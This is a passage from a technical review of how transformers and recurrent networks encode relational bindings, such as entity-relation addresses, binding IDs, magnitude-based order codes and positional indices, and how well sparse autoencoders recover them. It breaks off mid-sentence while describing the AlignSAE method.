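*Additive Relational Bindings in Transformers*, a 2026 ICML workshop paper, studies a small transformer that answers questions about facts in its prompt. *Investigating Relational Composition*, a participant's write-up of what appears to be the same project, describes the task and model. Each prompt lists five to eight facts of the form "Alice lives-in Paris" and ends with a question such as "lives-in Alice ?". The question reverses the order of entity and relation so that the model can't answer by finding the earlier "Alice lives-in" and copying the next token. The model has two layers, two attention heads per layer and 256 numbers per token. After training on 16 million examples, it answered every test question correctly.

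After the first layer, the vector at each comma encodes the fact just before it. One head writes the answer ("Paris"), which the researchers call the payload. The other head writes the entity and the relation ("Alice" and "lives-in"), which form the fact's address. Linear probes recover the payload from the first head's output and the full address from the second's with 100% accuracy.

To see how the model builds an address, the researchers averaged the address vectors for each of 1,000 entity-relation pairs and compared the averages with a sum:

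$$\text{address}(E, R) \approx \mu + u_E + v_R$$

Here $\mu$ is the same for every pair, $u_E$ depends only on the entity and $v_R$ only on the relation. This model explained 99.8% of the variance between pairs, and even the worst-fitting pair had a cosine similarity of 0.992 with its prediction. Judging by the figures, there appear to be 100 entities and 10 relations, so about 110 vectors approximate 1,000 pair averages. Because the researchers first averaged over occurrences of each pair, the 99.8% doesn't account for variation between those occurrences.

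This sum doesn't record order, but the roles are still clear because "Alice" can't be a relation and "lives-in" can't be an entity. Paris is linked to Alice because the vector at one comma contains both. The two heads keep the address and the payload separate, much like the slots in additive matrix binding.

The second layer compares the question with every comma and attends to the best match. A sum is also enough for this step. Suppose a matching entity and a matching relation each add one point to a comma's score, and the facts are "Alice lives-in Paris", "Alice works-in Rome" and "Bob lives-in Oslo". If the question is where Alice lives, the commas score 2, 1 and 1. In the real model, both second-layer heads gave the correct comma the highest score in every test prompt.

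The researchers also copied an address that matched the question onto a comma belonging to a different fact. After that, the model didn't clearly favour either answer, as expected when two commas match equally well. When they also corrupted the original address, the model switched to the other fact's answer, and the average gap between the two answers' scores went from 24.46 in favour of the original to 24.49 in favour of the other. This shows that the model uses the address to choose what to retrieve. It doesn't show whether the 0.2% that the sum leaves out matters, because the researchers moved whole vectors rather than the sum's predictions.

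### The score for a missing joint latent

The researchers trained SAEs on the output of the address head and on the residual stream after the first layer, where address and payload are combined. Each SAE had 1,024 latents, of which eight were active on average. The reconstructions explained about 99.9% and 99.7% of the variance, respectively, and the model kept its full accuracy when it ran on them.

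The test of whether the latents matched the concepts used the single latent that best identified each entity, relation, payload or pair. Each of these latents was scored by F1, which combines precision (how often the concept is present when the latent fires) and recall (how often the latent fires when the concept is present). A perfect detector scores 1. The scores were averaged for each type of concept.

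The scores are easier to interpret next to those of two hypothetical dictionaries, one with a clean latent for every entity and every relation, and one with a clean latent for every entity-relation pair. The calculation assumes 100 entities and 10 relations that occur equally often.

| Concept | Where | SAE's score | One latent per entity and per relation | One latent per pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
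| Entity | Address head | 0.585 | 1 | 0.18 |
| Relation | Address head | 0.778 | 1 | 0.02 |
| Entity-relation pair | Residual stream | 0.195 | 0.18 | 1 |
| Payload | Residual stream | 0.958 | 1 | 1 |

The 0.18 in the pair row is the F1 score for using the "Alice" latent to detect "Alice lives-in". The latent fires on every "Alice lives-in" fact, so its recall is 1. But only one in ten facts about Alice is about where she lives, so its precision is 0.1. The F1 score is therefore 2 × 0.1 × 1 / (0.1 + 1), or about 0.18.

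The SAE's score of 0.195 for pairs is therefore about what a perfect dictionary of separate parts would get. If the model builds its addresses by adding, a faithful dictionary shouldn't have a latent for "Alice lives-in", though *Additive Relational Bindings in Transformers* presents the lack of clean latents for whole addresses as something SAEs miss. Wattenberg and Viégas predicted that a capable SAE trained on an additive code would learn the parts. A pair score near 1 would have been worse, since it would mean that the SAE, which had enough latents (1,024) to memorise 1,000 combinations, had done so and hidden the simple rule behind them.

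The SAE's scores for entities (0.585) and relations (0.778) are more troubling. A perfect dictionary of parts would score 1 on both. The SAE reconstructed the vectors almost exactly, and a linear probe on the same vectors makes no mistakes. The scores rule out a dictionary made up only of pairs, which would have scored 0.18 and 0.02. The SAE learned something closer to the true parts, but it did not give each part its own latent.

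### Possible reasons for the blurred parts

A shortage of dimensions or latents is an unlikely cause. If each head works in 128 dimensions, the usual choice for a model of this size, the 110 entity and relation vectors could all be linearly independent. The SAE also had about nine latents for every part to be recovered.

That surplus may have been the problem. If two latents split the facts about Alice evenly, each has perfect precision but a recall of 0.5, which gives an F1 of 0.67. With three latents, the score drops to 0.5. The entity score of 0.585 lies between these values, so it could come from ordinary feature splitting. But a latent that always fires for both Alice and Bob also scores 0.67, because half of its activations are wrong. F1 alone is therefore not enough to distinguish split latents, which someone could group to recover "Alice", from a latent that mixes two concepts.

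The number of active latents may also have lowered the scores. An address has two parts, but the SAE used eight active latents on average to represent it. An SAE can mix features when it has too many active latents as well as when it has too few, and Chanin and Garriga-Alonso propose a way to look for the right number without knowing the true features. A latent that mixes several features tends to overlap with other latents, so they measured the average overlap between latent directions at different numbers of active latents. In a toy model with 11 active features on average, the overlap was lowest at 11 active latents. Training the entity-relation SAE with two, three and four active latents and comparing the overlaps would be a simple check, and it could well raise the scores.

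But the SAE on the residual stream also had eight active latents, and it scored 0.958 on payloads. The payload may be a stronger signal. An attention head's weights add up to one, so the payload head can put all its weight on a single token, while the address head must split its weight between the entity and the relation. Each part of the address is then probably smaller, and representing a small part badly adds less to an SAE's reconstruction error. Comparing the lengths of the three kinds of vector could test this guess.

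The participant's write-up does not call this a full case of dark matter. Much of the structure does appear in latents, though less neatly than the probes and interventions suggest.

### The same latents at different strengths

*Order by Scale*, a 2025 NeurIPS workshop paper, studies a transformer that compresses a pair of tokens into a single vector and then copies them in the right order. The researchers expected that a network might use additive matrix binding, but theirs used a weighted sum of the two token vectors, with different weights for the first and the second. This stores the order without giving the two items separate directions.

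Let $x$ stand for a duck and $y$ for a capybara, as perpendicular vectors of length one, and suppose the first item gets a weight of 0.8 and the second a weight of 0.4. The two orders are then

$$\text{duck first: } 0.8x + 0.4y \qquad\qquad \text{capybara first: } 0.4x + 0.8y$$

An SAE with one latent for each animal reconstructs both vectors exactly. The same two latents are active in each case, so the order shows only in their strengths. The duck latent is at 0.8 in one case and 0.4 in the other, and the stronger latent corresponds to the animal that came first. Each animal keeps a single direction, so there are no echo features.

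The code is relative because the order depends only on which latent is stronger. If a later step halves the whole vector, "duck first" becomes $0.4x + 0.2y$. The duck latent is still the stronger of the two, but it now has the strength that used to mean "second", so reading the order from it alone would give the wrong answer.

An SAE's sparsity rule can change what survives. A JumpReLU latent with a threshold of 0.5 would fire for the first item and stay silent for the second, so the active latents would show which animal came first and lose the other one. An L1 penalty has a stranger effect. Suppose the dictionary also has a merged latent along $m = (x+y)/\sqrt{2}$. Then

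$$0.8x + 0.4y = 0.57m + 0.4x \qquad\qquad 0.4x + 0.8y = 0.57m + 0.4y$$

The total strength falls from 1.2 to 0.97, so this version has a lower penalty. Merging usually hides structure, but here it would reveal the order, because the duck latent is now active only when the duck comes first. Each pair of items needs its own merged latent, which makes 4,950 for 100 items, so an SAE would probably do this only for common pairs.

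### One latent that changes the order

*Sparse Autoencoders Can Learn Graded Latents for Relational Composition* (2026) followed up by training SAEs on this copying model and found "graded latents", whose strengths, not just whether they were active, corresponded to different orders. In one SAE, the strength of a single latent had a correlation of 0.807 with how much more the model attended to the first token than to the second, which accounts for about 65% of the variation in that difference.

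For 98% of the latents in that SAE, the correlation was below 0.004 in absolute value. Part of the contrast may be trivial, because a latent that almost never fires can't correlate with much.

Scaling the graded latent caused the model to swap its two output tokens in 49.8% of all cases, and in 77.8% of the cases where the latent was active. Scaling has no effect when the latent is zero, so the latent must have been active in about 64% of cases. A latent active this often is unlikely to represent a particular token, and seems to represent order in general. The intervention also shows that the model depends on the direction the latent writes to.

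This counts against the view that SAEs can't represent relations. Like the quantity phrases that Clarke and colleagues found in Gemma, it also shows that how strongly a latent activates can carry meaning that a list of active latents leaves out. The duck latent from the example above fires equally often in both orders, so as a detector of "duck first" it would score 0.67 if every activation counted, but 1 with a cut-off at 0.6.

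The result is a little awkward for the idea of a pure magnitude code, though. In the duck example, order has no direction of its own, so no single latent could control it for every pair of tokens. One possible explanation is that each token's vector also contains a part for its position, $p_1$ or $p_2$. If the model puts a weight of $\alpha$ on the first token and $1 - \alpha$ on the second, the result is

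$$\alpha(x + p_1) + (1-\alpha)(y + p_2) = \alpha x + (1-\alpha)y + p_2 + \alpha(p_1 - p_2)$$

The last term has the same direction for all tokens, and its strength grows with the attention on the first token. A latent along $p_1 - p_2$ would behave much like the one in the study. The model would then have an order feature after all, one with graded strength. Removing that direction from the activations and checking whether the model still orders its outputs correctly would help settle whether it has such a feature.

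The study reports these figures for one latent in one SAE, so they show that such latents can exist but not how reliably SAEs learn them.

### Magnitude codes in recurrent networks

Some networks other than transformers also store order in magnitudes. In *Recurrent Neural Networks Learn to Store and Generate Sequences using Non-Linear Representations*, Csordás, Manning and colleagues (2024) studied gated recurrent units (GRUs), which are recurrent networks with a single state vector and gates that control how much of that vector each new token can overwrite. They trained GRUs with states of 48 to 1,024 numbers to repeat sequences of up to nine tokens drawn from 30 symbols.

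In the smallest networks, all the gates close gradually as the sequence goes on, so each token enters the state at a smaller scale than the last. Csordás and colleagues built a simplified version in which each token's weight is 0.4 times the previous one. The sequence "b, d, a" then becomes

$$h = v_b + 0.4\,v_d + 0.16\,v_a$$

To repeat the sequence, the network outputs "b", the token that dominates the vector. It then receives "b" as its next input and subtracts it, which leaves $0.4v_d + 0.16v_a$. Now "d" dominates, and so on. The ratio has to be below 0.5 so that all the later tokens together can't outweigh the current one. Csordás and colleagues call these onion representations because the network peels off one layer at a time.

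To test this on the trained GRUs, the researchers changed one token in the stored sequence and checked whether the network then repeated the edited sequence. They tried three methods. The first replaced a part of the state that belonged to a single position, and the second replaced parts that belonged to two neighbouring tokens. The third, the onion method, added the difference between the new and old tokens' vectors, scaled for the position.

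| Method of editing | 64 numbers | 128 | 256 | 512 | 1,024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate subspace per position | 0% | 1% | 18% | 91% | 100% |
| Separate subspace per pair of neighbours | 1% | 54% | 97% | 100% | 100% |
| Onion (scaled by position) | 87% | 89% | 91% | 95% | 94% |

Small networks rely on scale, while large ones give each position its own subspace. The onion method also works on the large networks, and the researchers suggest this is because it can imitate their gates closely enough. A successful edit based on magnitudes therefore doesn't show that a network stores order in magnitudes. The evidence that small networks do so also depends on the failure of the other two methods on them.

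A linear probe recovered the whole sequence from a 64-number state in 1% of cases, while a probe that removed one token at a time succeeded in 97%. In networks of the same size trained without feeding their outputs back in, a linear probe succeeded in 89% of cases. Without that feedback, the networks could not remove tokens one at a time, and they learned a more linear code.

An SAE would have trouble with an onion representation because later tokens contribute so little variance. In the simplified version, a token's share of the variance falls by a factor of 0.16 at each step, so the fifth token and everything after it make up less than 0.1% of the total. An SAE that explained 99.9% of the variance could therefore miss the last five tokens of a nine-token sequence. Repeated tokens cause another problem. The sequence "b, d, b" becomes $1.16\,v_b + 0.4\,v_d$, so the second "b" only adds 0.16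 to the strength of one latent, which shrinkage from an L1 penalty could easily erase. The two-item code from *Order by Scale* is much easier to recover because both tokens are large.

Csordás and colleagues present onions as a counterexample to the strong form of the linear representation hypothesis, which claims that networks use only linear codes. An onion vector is still a weighted sum of fixed token directions, but no direction represents "d in second place". Whether this counts as a failure of the hypothesis depends on whether the weights may carry meaning of their own.

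### How much carries over to large models

The GRU results suggest that a network's size relative to its task affects the code it learns. A large language model has thousands of dimensions but also far more to store, so it isn't obvious which kind of code it would learn, as Csordás and colleagues point out. They add that onion representations suit only sequences that the network reads out in a fixed order. Users can ask a language model about any fact in a text at any time. The two transformers are also simpler than real ones in ways that matter for SAEs, since they have no neuron layers and each does a single task. The entity-relation SAEs were trained only on vectors at commas, which contain a handful of concepts, while an SAE for a language model trains on every kind of token.

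Still, something like the two-part address exists in larger models. In *Cell-Based Representation of Relational Binding in Language Models*, Dai, Heinzerling and Inui (2026) gave Llama 3 8B and Qwen3 8B short texts with several facts about each of several entities, such as where people were born and where they live now. From the model's activation at each answer word, they predicted which entity the word belonged to (the first, second or third mentioned) and which relation, numbered the same way. Between two and five directions in a middle layer were enough for a nearly perfect fit. Plotted along the top two directions, the answers form a grid, with entities along one axis and relations along the other.

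Dai and colleagues moved an answer word's activation around in this plane. The model's score for that answer was highest when the activation was in the cell for the matching entity and relation, and fell smoothly with distance from that cell. Perturbing the activations within the plane reduced accuracy, while perturbing them along random directions had little or no effect. Shifting the question's relation coordinate by one step pushed the model towards the answer for the next relation.

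In the small transformer, the address encodes the entity and the relation, while in Llama and Qwen the coordinates encode the order in which the text introduced them. The large models' code therefore combines the two toy codes. It adds an entity part to a relation part, and it seems to record each one's position in the order by how far the activation lies along a direction.

An SAE could represent such a coordinate with one graded latent that is stronger for the third entity than for the second, or with several latents that each cover part of the range. Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2026), in *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, found the second pattern in Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku, which tracks the number of characters in a line of text to decide where to break it. The model stores the count along a curve in a low-dimensional space, and each of a family of sparse features responds to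 one stretch of the curve, much as a place cell in an animal's brain responds to one location. Several latents suit a curve because a single direction can't follow the bend. On a straight axis, one latent is enough, so the same latents could be active for the second and third entities. Dai and colleagues used regression and interventions, not SAEs, so which of these happens in Llama remains to be tested.

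## How language models link entities across words

Dai and colleagues found coordinates at answer words in Llama and Qwen that stand for something like "second person, first fact" rather than a name. Identifying that person requires looking at the vector of another word.

Suppose a model marks related words with a shared tag, and it reads two texts that differ only in who lives where:

| Word | Alice lives in Paris, Bob in Rome | Alice lives in Rome, Bob in Paris |
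|---|---|---|
| Alice | Alice + tag 1 | Alice + tag 1 |
| Bob | Bob + tag 2 | Bob + tag 2 |
| Paris | Paris + tag 1 | Paris + tag 2 |
| Rome | Rome + tag 2 | Rome + tag 1 |

No vector in the table contains both a person and a city. The model can still answer questions about the text because an attention head scores pairs of tokens and can give a high score to two vectors whose tags match. An SAE that processes one vector at a time can at best list "Paris" and "tag 1" for one word and "Alice" and "tag 1" for another, so someone has to compare the two lists to find the relation.

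### Differences between token vectors

One way to store a relation is in the difference between two words' vectors. BERT, a Google language model from 2018, seems to store grammar this way. In a dependency parse, a sentence is a tree in which each word hangs from the word it depends on, and the distance between two words is the number of links on the path between them. In 2019, John Hewitt and Christopher Manning found a single matrix $M$ that recovers these distances from a middle layer of BERT:

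$$\lVert M t_i - M t_j \rVert^2 \approx d(w_i, w_j)$$

Here $t_i$ is the vector of word $w_i$, and $d$ is the distance in the tree. The square comes from placing the main verb at the origin and giving every link its own perpendicular direction of length one. In "big dog bites man", "bites" is at 0, "dog" at $e_1$, "man" at $e_2$ and "big" at $e_1 + e_3$. The difference between "big" and "man" is $e_1 + e_3 - e_2$, whose squared length is 3, the number of links on the path between them.

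Adding the same vector to every word vector in the sentence would change an SAE's input at each word but not the distances between the word vectors. The tree is therefore a property of the whole set of vectors.

The direction of the difference may also encode the type of link. *A polar coordinate system represents syntax in large language models* (2024) trains a probe on pairs of linked words so that links of the same type point the same way and links of different types are perpendicular. If "subject of" always has the same direction, an ordinary SAE might find one latent for subjects and another for objects. But in a sentence with two clauses, each with a subject and an object, these latents would not show which subject goes with which object.

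A more general scheme, which Alberto Paccanaro and Geoffrey Hinton proposed in 2001, uses a matrix and an offset for each relation:

$$t_i \approx A\,t_j + b$$

For "capital of", the same $A$ and $b$ should take France to Paris and Japan to Tokyo. If $A$ leaves vectors unchanged, each capital's vector differs from its country's by $b$, as in word analogies. Otherwise the difference is $(A - I)\,t_j + b$, which varies by country. Evan Hernandez and colleagues reported in 2023 that language models represent some relations in roughly this way.

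Linear maps suit facts that a model learned in training, since the weights can store $A$ and $b$, but they do not explain how a model represents a fact from its current input. Alice may live in Paris in one text and in Rome in the next. No fixed map from people to cities can be right for both texts, so the activations must contain the link between Alice and her city.

### Pointers to another position

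Programmers link two pieces of data by storing the memory address of one next to the other. Wattenberg and Viégas describe a transformer's version of this, in which a token's vector includes the position of a related token:

$$r(t_i, t_j) = t_i + A_r\,p_j$$

The vector $p_j$ represents position $j$, and the matrix $A_r$ represents the relation. Their example is a 2024 study of entity tracking by Nikhil Prakash and colleagues, who found attention heads that seem to move and read positional information to connect an entity with facts about it elsewhere in the text.

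An SAE could learn such pointers because $p_j$ is the same in every text. There might be many, since 1,000 token positions and ten relations would allow 10,000 directions. Each would mean something like "see token 37", which is useless without the text. SAEs do learn latents for positions in the simplest case. *understanding positional features in layer 0 saes*, an informal research note, examines such latents in GPT-2 small, which adds a learned position vector to every token before its first layer.

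Newer models such as LLaMA use rotary embeddings, which bring in position only when an attention head compares two tokens, instead of adding position vectors to the residual stream. If these models use pointers, they have to build their own record of position.

### Binding IDs

Feng and Steinhardt (2023), in *How do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?*, found that language models link entities with something like the shared identifiers that link records in a database. They mostly used LLaMA 30B and short texts in which, for example, Alice lives in the capital of France and Bob in the capital of Thailand. To find out which activations matter, they copied in the activations for one word from a different text and asked the model where each person lives. Replacing the activations for "France" with those for another country changed the answer about Alice but not the answer about Bob.

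The model could also produce that result by matching people and countries by position. To rule this out, they changed the rotary embeddings so that the two countries' activations appeared to have swapped places. The answers barely changed. They concluded that the model attaches an abstract label, which they call a binding ID, to each person and to the matching country.

They then tested whether the label is simply a vector added to the word's own representation. For an attribute $a$ in pair $k$, this means

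$$\Gamma_A(a, k) = f_A(a) + b_A(k)$$

and entities have a corresponding formula with their own vectors $b_E(k)$. The vectors $b$ can't be measured alone, but the difference between pair 1 and pair 0 can be estimated by averaging over many texts. Feng and Steinhardt averaged over 500 samples, then added the difference to the first attribute and subtracted it from the second. If the formula is right, this swaps the labels, and the model should answer each question with the other person's country.

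| Edit | Original answer, first person | Original answer, second person |
|---|---|---|
| None | 99% | 100% |
| Swap the countries' labels | 0% | 3% |
| Swap the people's labels | 0% | 1% |
| Swap both | 97% | 99% |
| Add random vectors to the countries | 98% | 100% |

Swapping both sets of labels restores the original pairs, so the formula predicts the high accuracy in that row. The random vectors had the same length as the real ones.

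The labels also have a geometry. Feng and Steinhardt removed the label from one pair and replaced it with various mixtures of the known ones. When the two pairs' labels were close together, the model was right about half the time, as if it were guessing. When they were far apart, it was nearly always right, even with mixtures that it would not normally produce. Wattenberg and Viégas summarise this as a low-rank matrix $A_{\text{id}}$ that picks out the part of a vector used for labels. Two tokens count as bound when

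$$A_{\text{id}}\,t_1 \approx A_{\text{id}}\,t_2$$

Labels taken from one task often worked in another. In texts with three people, where chance is 33%, the model reached 88% accuracy with labels from the same task, 71% with labels from a task about coloured shapes and 47% with labels from a task about biographies. The swaps worked in every sufficiently large model from the LLaMA and Pythia families, and worked better in larger models. On one question-answering task, however, the researchers found a different mechanism from binding IDs, which they call direct binding.

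### Why an arbitrary ID would be hard to learn

A binding ID only has to differ from the other IDs in the same text. Wattenberg and Viégas point out that a model could therefore use IDs that are effectively random from one text to the next, and that dictionary learning and linear probes might then both fail to find a useful signal.

Suppose that IDs occupy 20 dimensions of the residual stream and that each text draws its IDs at random from all directions in that space, with an average squared length of 1. To reconstruct these IDs, an SAE must cover every axis. This takes 40 latents, one for each end of each axis, and about 20 of them are active whenever a token has an ID. Each axis accounts for only 0.05 of the squared length on average. If the sparsity penalty for activating a latent exceeds the resulting reduction in reconstruction error, the SAE will leave the ID out, and the binding information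 will end up in the reconstruction error.

If the SAE does cover the space, the 40 latents have no individual meaning. Rotating all the axes together would fit the data equally well, so SAEs trained from different random starting points would probably learn different axes, like the unstable latents that Gerasimov and colleagues found in GPT-2. A probe can't find a meaningful direction either, because no direction stands for "belongs with Alice" in every text.

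If the model uses the same five IDs in every text, one for each pair in order, five latents are enough. Only one is active per token, and it accounts for the whole squared length. SAEs handle this kind of data well.

Feng and Steinhardt's results favour the second case. If each text had random IDs, averaging over 500 samples would cancel nearly all of them and leave a vector about a twentieth as long as a real ID. Their averaged vectors reversed almost every answer, so the labels for "first pair" and "second pair" must be largely the same across texts. The worst case for SAEs therefore did not occur in the experiment that suggested it, though the texts were short and followed templates, and a model might behave differently on a novel.

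### Numbered entities

Later work more explicitly describes the labels as numbers. *Representational Analysis of Binding in Language Models* (2024), which preceded the cell-based study by the same group, finds a direction that encodes the order in which entities and attributes appear. Moving activations along that direction made models swap bindings and assign a new attribute to an entity.

The cell-based study extends this to two numbers, one for the entity and one for the relation, and also tests how the model finds the cell that a question refers to. The texts give each person a birthplace and a current home, and the questions, such as "like Sean to Perm, Jose to?", never name the relation. Dai and colleagues propose that the model takes the relation's number from "Perm" and the entity's number from "Jose", and combines them at the last token of the question. Changing either number, at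 the words it came from or at the last token, moved the model's scores towards the answer in the neighbouring cell. The numbers were easiest to read in layers 10 to 20, and the fit failed, as expected, when the researchers shuffled the labels.

The grids for different kinds of text, such as texts about cities and objects, are shifted copies of one another. An SAE might therefore represent them all with one set of latents for the numbers, using latents for the topic to add the shift.

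An SAE should thus learn an orderly index much more easily than a random ID, and there are signs that SAEs do learn latents for such an index. In short stories, people have noticed latents that fire on later mentions of the first character, whoever that is, and others that fire on later mentions of the second. *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* (2025) studies latents that fire on a large share of all tokens, which researchers often dismiss as training noise. Its categories include latents that track position and latents involved in binding within a context. Neither finding shows that the latents encode the labels that the swapping experiments changed.

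Such latents are also easy to misread. A "second entity" latent fires on Bob in one text, a table in another and a company in a third. Someone who labels latents from their most strongly activating texts would see little in common between these words unless they noticed that each refers to the second entity in its text.

### When the numbering blurs

Most of these experiments used short lists. In *Mixing Mechanisms*, Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger (2025) tested nine models, with 2 to 72 billion parameters, on lists of 20 groups, such as a person and a food they love. They ran a model on two texts and copied the vector at the last token of one text's question into the other's, just before the model looked up the answer. They arranged the names and foods so that each way of looking up an answer would give a different result.

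Suppose the copied vector comes from a question about Ann, who is second in her text and loves pie. In the other text, Ann is first and loves ale, the second person loves jam, and someone else loves pie. If the vector encodes "second person", the model should answer "jam". If it encodes the name "Ann", the model should answer "ale". If it contains a direct pointer to the answer, the model should answer "pie". Gur-Arieh and colleagues call these the positional, lexical and reflexive mechanisms.

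The positional mechanism dominated for the first and last groups on the list. In the middle, it accounted for only about 20% of answers, and many of the others were near misses, such as the food of a neighbouring person. The position seems to become imprecise there, more like "about the tenth" than "tenth". The other two mechanisms are more precise, and the model relies on them where the position is unreliable.

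Which of these mechanisms takes over depends on word order, because attention can only look backwards. In "Ann loves ale", the vector at "ale" can contain information about Ann, so the model can answer "What does Ann love?" by searching for the food whose vector contains that information. The vector at "Ann" can't contain information about "ale", which comes later, so the model needs a pointer to "Ann" to answer "Who loves ale?" To check that this pointer was not just the answer itself, the researchers copied a vector from one text into the model's processing of a second text, which did not contain the first text's answer. The model did not produce that answer, but it did when they copied the vector one layer later, after the lookup.

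A simple formula combined the three mechanisms, using a bell curve to represent the blurred position. Its predictions had a similarity of 0.95 to the model's output, where 1 is a perfect match. A formula that used only an exact position scored 0.44, slightly worse than assuming that every answer was equally likely (0.50). When long filler text separated the groups, the lexical mechanism weakened and the positional one became less precise for the early groups.

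This mixture is partly favorable for SAEs. Under the lexical mechanism, the vector at "ale" contains a component that stands for Ann, which could be the same in every text where Ann is the owner. This would be an echo feature, "Ann as the owner of this item", and an SAE reading only the word "ale" could show the binding. An imprecise position number is harder to use. If the latents for the ninth, tenth and eleventh person all fire weakly, comparing the active latents on two tokens will not reliably show whether they belong to the same person. Gur-Arieh and colleagues did not use SAEs, so how much of each signal an SAE would capture is unknown.

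Training data seems to affect the mixture of linking methods a model uses. *Seeing to Generalize* (2026) compares models trained only on text with models also trained on images, on a task that matches colours to shapes. The text-only models find the positions of the colour and the shape separately, and never copy one word's content into the other's vector. The models also trained on images first copy the colour into the vector at the shape. An SAE trained on that vector could have one latent active for the colour and another for the shape. In the text-only models, the pair exists only as two matching positions.

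### Relations among more than two words

Some relations involve several items, as in "Ann sold Ben the car". Kobrosly (2026), in *Relational Rank Geometry in Transformers*, looks for such relations in the joint arrangement of three to six token vectors in Llama models with 8, 70 and 405 billion parameters. Three vectors in space can be arranged like the thumb and first two fingers of a left or right hand, and the sign of a determinant distinguishes the two. Kobrosly measures how consistent this handedness is for words in the same relation and compares it with scrambled groups. True groups were more consistent at every model size, but for relations with three items the advantage fell from 0.64 in the smallest model to 0.11 in the largest, on a scale where differences would not normally exceed 1.

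Kobrosly also changed the 70B and 405B models' answers by editing the vectors at YES and NO markers in a grid that listed which items were related. Shifting all the markers by the same amount did almost nothing, while giving them the relative arrangement from a different grid changed the answers to match that grid. This shows that the models use the arrangement, but not that an SAE would miss it. The two grids differed in which markers were YES and which were NO, and an SAE could record this one token at a time with a YES latent. The uniform shift had to fail because it cannot turn some markers into YES and others into NO.

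### Indirect objects in GPT-2 small

The most direct test of SAEs on a task that depends on roles uses sentences such as "When Ann and Tom left the office, Tom handed the keys to". The next word should be "Ann", the indirect object. GPT-2 small can predict this, and in 2022 Kevin Wang and colleagues worked out roughly how. Some attention heads detect which name occurs twice and where. Others use this information to steer the final heads away from that name, so that they copy the other name.

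Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2025), in *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control*, describe each sentence by three properties: the indirect object (IO), the repeated name or subject (S), and whether the indirect object comes first or second (Pos). They then build a dictionary by hand from these labels. The vector for "IO is Ann" is the average activation over sentences where Ann is the indirect object, minus the average over all sentences. Each activation is approximately

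$$a \approx \bar a + u_{\text{IO}} + u_{\text{S}} + u_{\text{Pos}}$$

The handmade dictionary has one vector for a name as the indirect object (IO) and another for the same name as the subject, so it already consists of concepts in roles. Replacing activations with sums of these vectors preserved most of the model's performance. Subtracting the vector for "IO is Ann" and adding the one for "IO is Mary" changed the model's prediction much as changing the name in the prompt would.

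The SAEs had to match this without labels. In the main test, the researchers removed one latent and added another to change one property of the sentence, then checked whether the model's prediction matched its prediction when they replaced the whole activation with the correct one. They also measured how much of the activation each edit replaced, because a dictionary with a latent for every combination of the three properties (about 100,000) could make any change with two latents by overwriting the whole activation.

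SAEs with an L1 penalty were clearly worse than the handmade dictionary. Gated SAEs, which use a separate step to decide which latents are active, and TopK SAEs came close to it, especially when Makelov and colleagues (2024) chose the best latents for each edit instead of those whose meaning fitted the edit. In the first version of their paper, before they tried these newer designs, they had concluded that SAEs fell short.

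The researchers designed the successful SAEs using their knowledge of the task. They trained them only on sentences of this form, and gave the TopK SAEs three active latents because they knew that three properties mattered. L1 SAEs trained on ordinary web text did worse. In a smaller test with a model trained on children's stories, TopK SAEs trained on ordinary stories could not reproduce the full effect of a handmade dictionary, even when the researchers changed eight latents.

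### Occlusion and over-splitting

One attention head in layer 10 uses information about both the indirect object and the subject, and removing either has about the same effect on the model's answer. Across 16 combinations of dictionary size and sparsity penalty, the best SAE had a reasonably accurate latent (an F1 score of at least 0.5) for 85% of the indirect-object names but only 10% of the subject names. Makelov and colleagues call this feature occlusion. The indirect-object vectors were slightly longer, and when the researchers shortened them, the SAEs found more of the subject names. An SAE's loss depends on a vector's length, not on its importance to the model, so a small difference in length can determine which of two equally useful concepts gets latents.

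The gap between 85% and 10% implies that most of the indirect-object latents were specific to that role. If each name fills both roles equally often, a latent that fires for "Ann" in either role is wrong half the time and scores 0.67 for each, so it would count as a latent for Ann both as indirect object and as subject. Few subject names had any latent, so latents that fire for both roles must have been rare.

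The other failure is feature over-splitting. At least ten latents shared the two-valued property Pos, and each fired on a small group of sentences with no obvious theme. If ten latents split one value evenly, each has an F1 score of only 0.18. SAEs with different random starts or different training data found similar latents more often than chance would predict, so the splitting was not just overfitting to one run. Makelov and colleagues note that it may even be the best sparse description of the activations.

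Pos is a two-valued version of the orderly index in binding experiments, since it records whether the indirect object comes first or second. Its encoding is the same in every sentence, which should make it easy to learn. The SAEs did capture it, but they split it into pieces that don't clearly correspond to "first" and "second". An orderly index therefore avoids the problem of random IDs, but an SAE may still not learn a clean latent for it.

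### Training a dictionary on differences

If relations are encoded in the differences between token vectors, training an SAE on those differences could find "relation features", as Wattenberg and Viégas suggest. Their main reason for thinking this might work is how BERT represents grammar. No published attempt seems to exist as of December 2026. The closest is *SAE on activation differences*, a post about an SAE with about 18,000 latents trained on the difference between the base and chat versions of Gemma 2 2B at the same token. That SAE found latents for changes in behaviour between the two versions rather than for relations between tokens.

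A text of 1,000 tokens has 999,000 ordered pairs, and most pairs of words have no particular relation. Anyone building the training set would therefore need a way to choose pairs, such as by grammatical links or high attention weights.

If each word's activation is a sparse sum of features, the difference between two activations contains the features of both words, with the second word's features negated. Latent strengths cannot be negative, so an SAE would need one latent for "dog" and another for "minus dog", and it might use most of its dictionary to learn ordinary concepts twice. Applying a matrix like Hewitt and Manning's $M$ first would remove much of this content, but they learned $M$ from sentences with labelled parse trees.

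Binding IDs pose a further problem. If two bound words have matching IDs, the IDs cancel in the difference between the words' activations, and only unrelated words leave a remainder. SAE latents represent what is present, so an SAE would have no latent for a match. Grammatical relations are a better candidate, because the difference between two linked words has a particular length and, if the polar probe's account is correct, a particular direction.

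## Dictionaries designed to represent structure

An SAE trained on differences between token vectors would still produce a flat list of directions. Other researchers have instead changed the dictionary by reserving latents for known relations, letting pairs of latents contribute their own terms to the reconstruction, arranging latents into trees or blocks, or grouping the latents of a trained SAE. Any of these could help with the duck and the capybara, but only if swapping the animals changes something a person can read.

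### One latent per relation

In *AlignSAE*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2025) reserved one latent, called a slot, for each relation in a list chosen in advance. They fine-tuned GPT-2 on invented biographies of 1,000 people and asked it questions about six relations: birth date, birth city, university, major, employer and city of work. The SAE had six slots and 10,000 ordinary latents.

They first trained the SAE in the usual way, with an L1 penalty. Then they added three terms to the loss:

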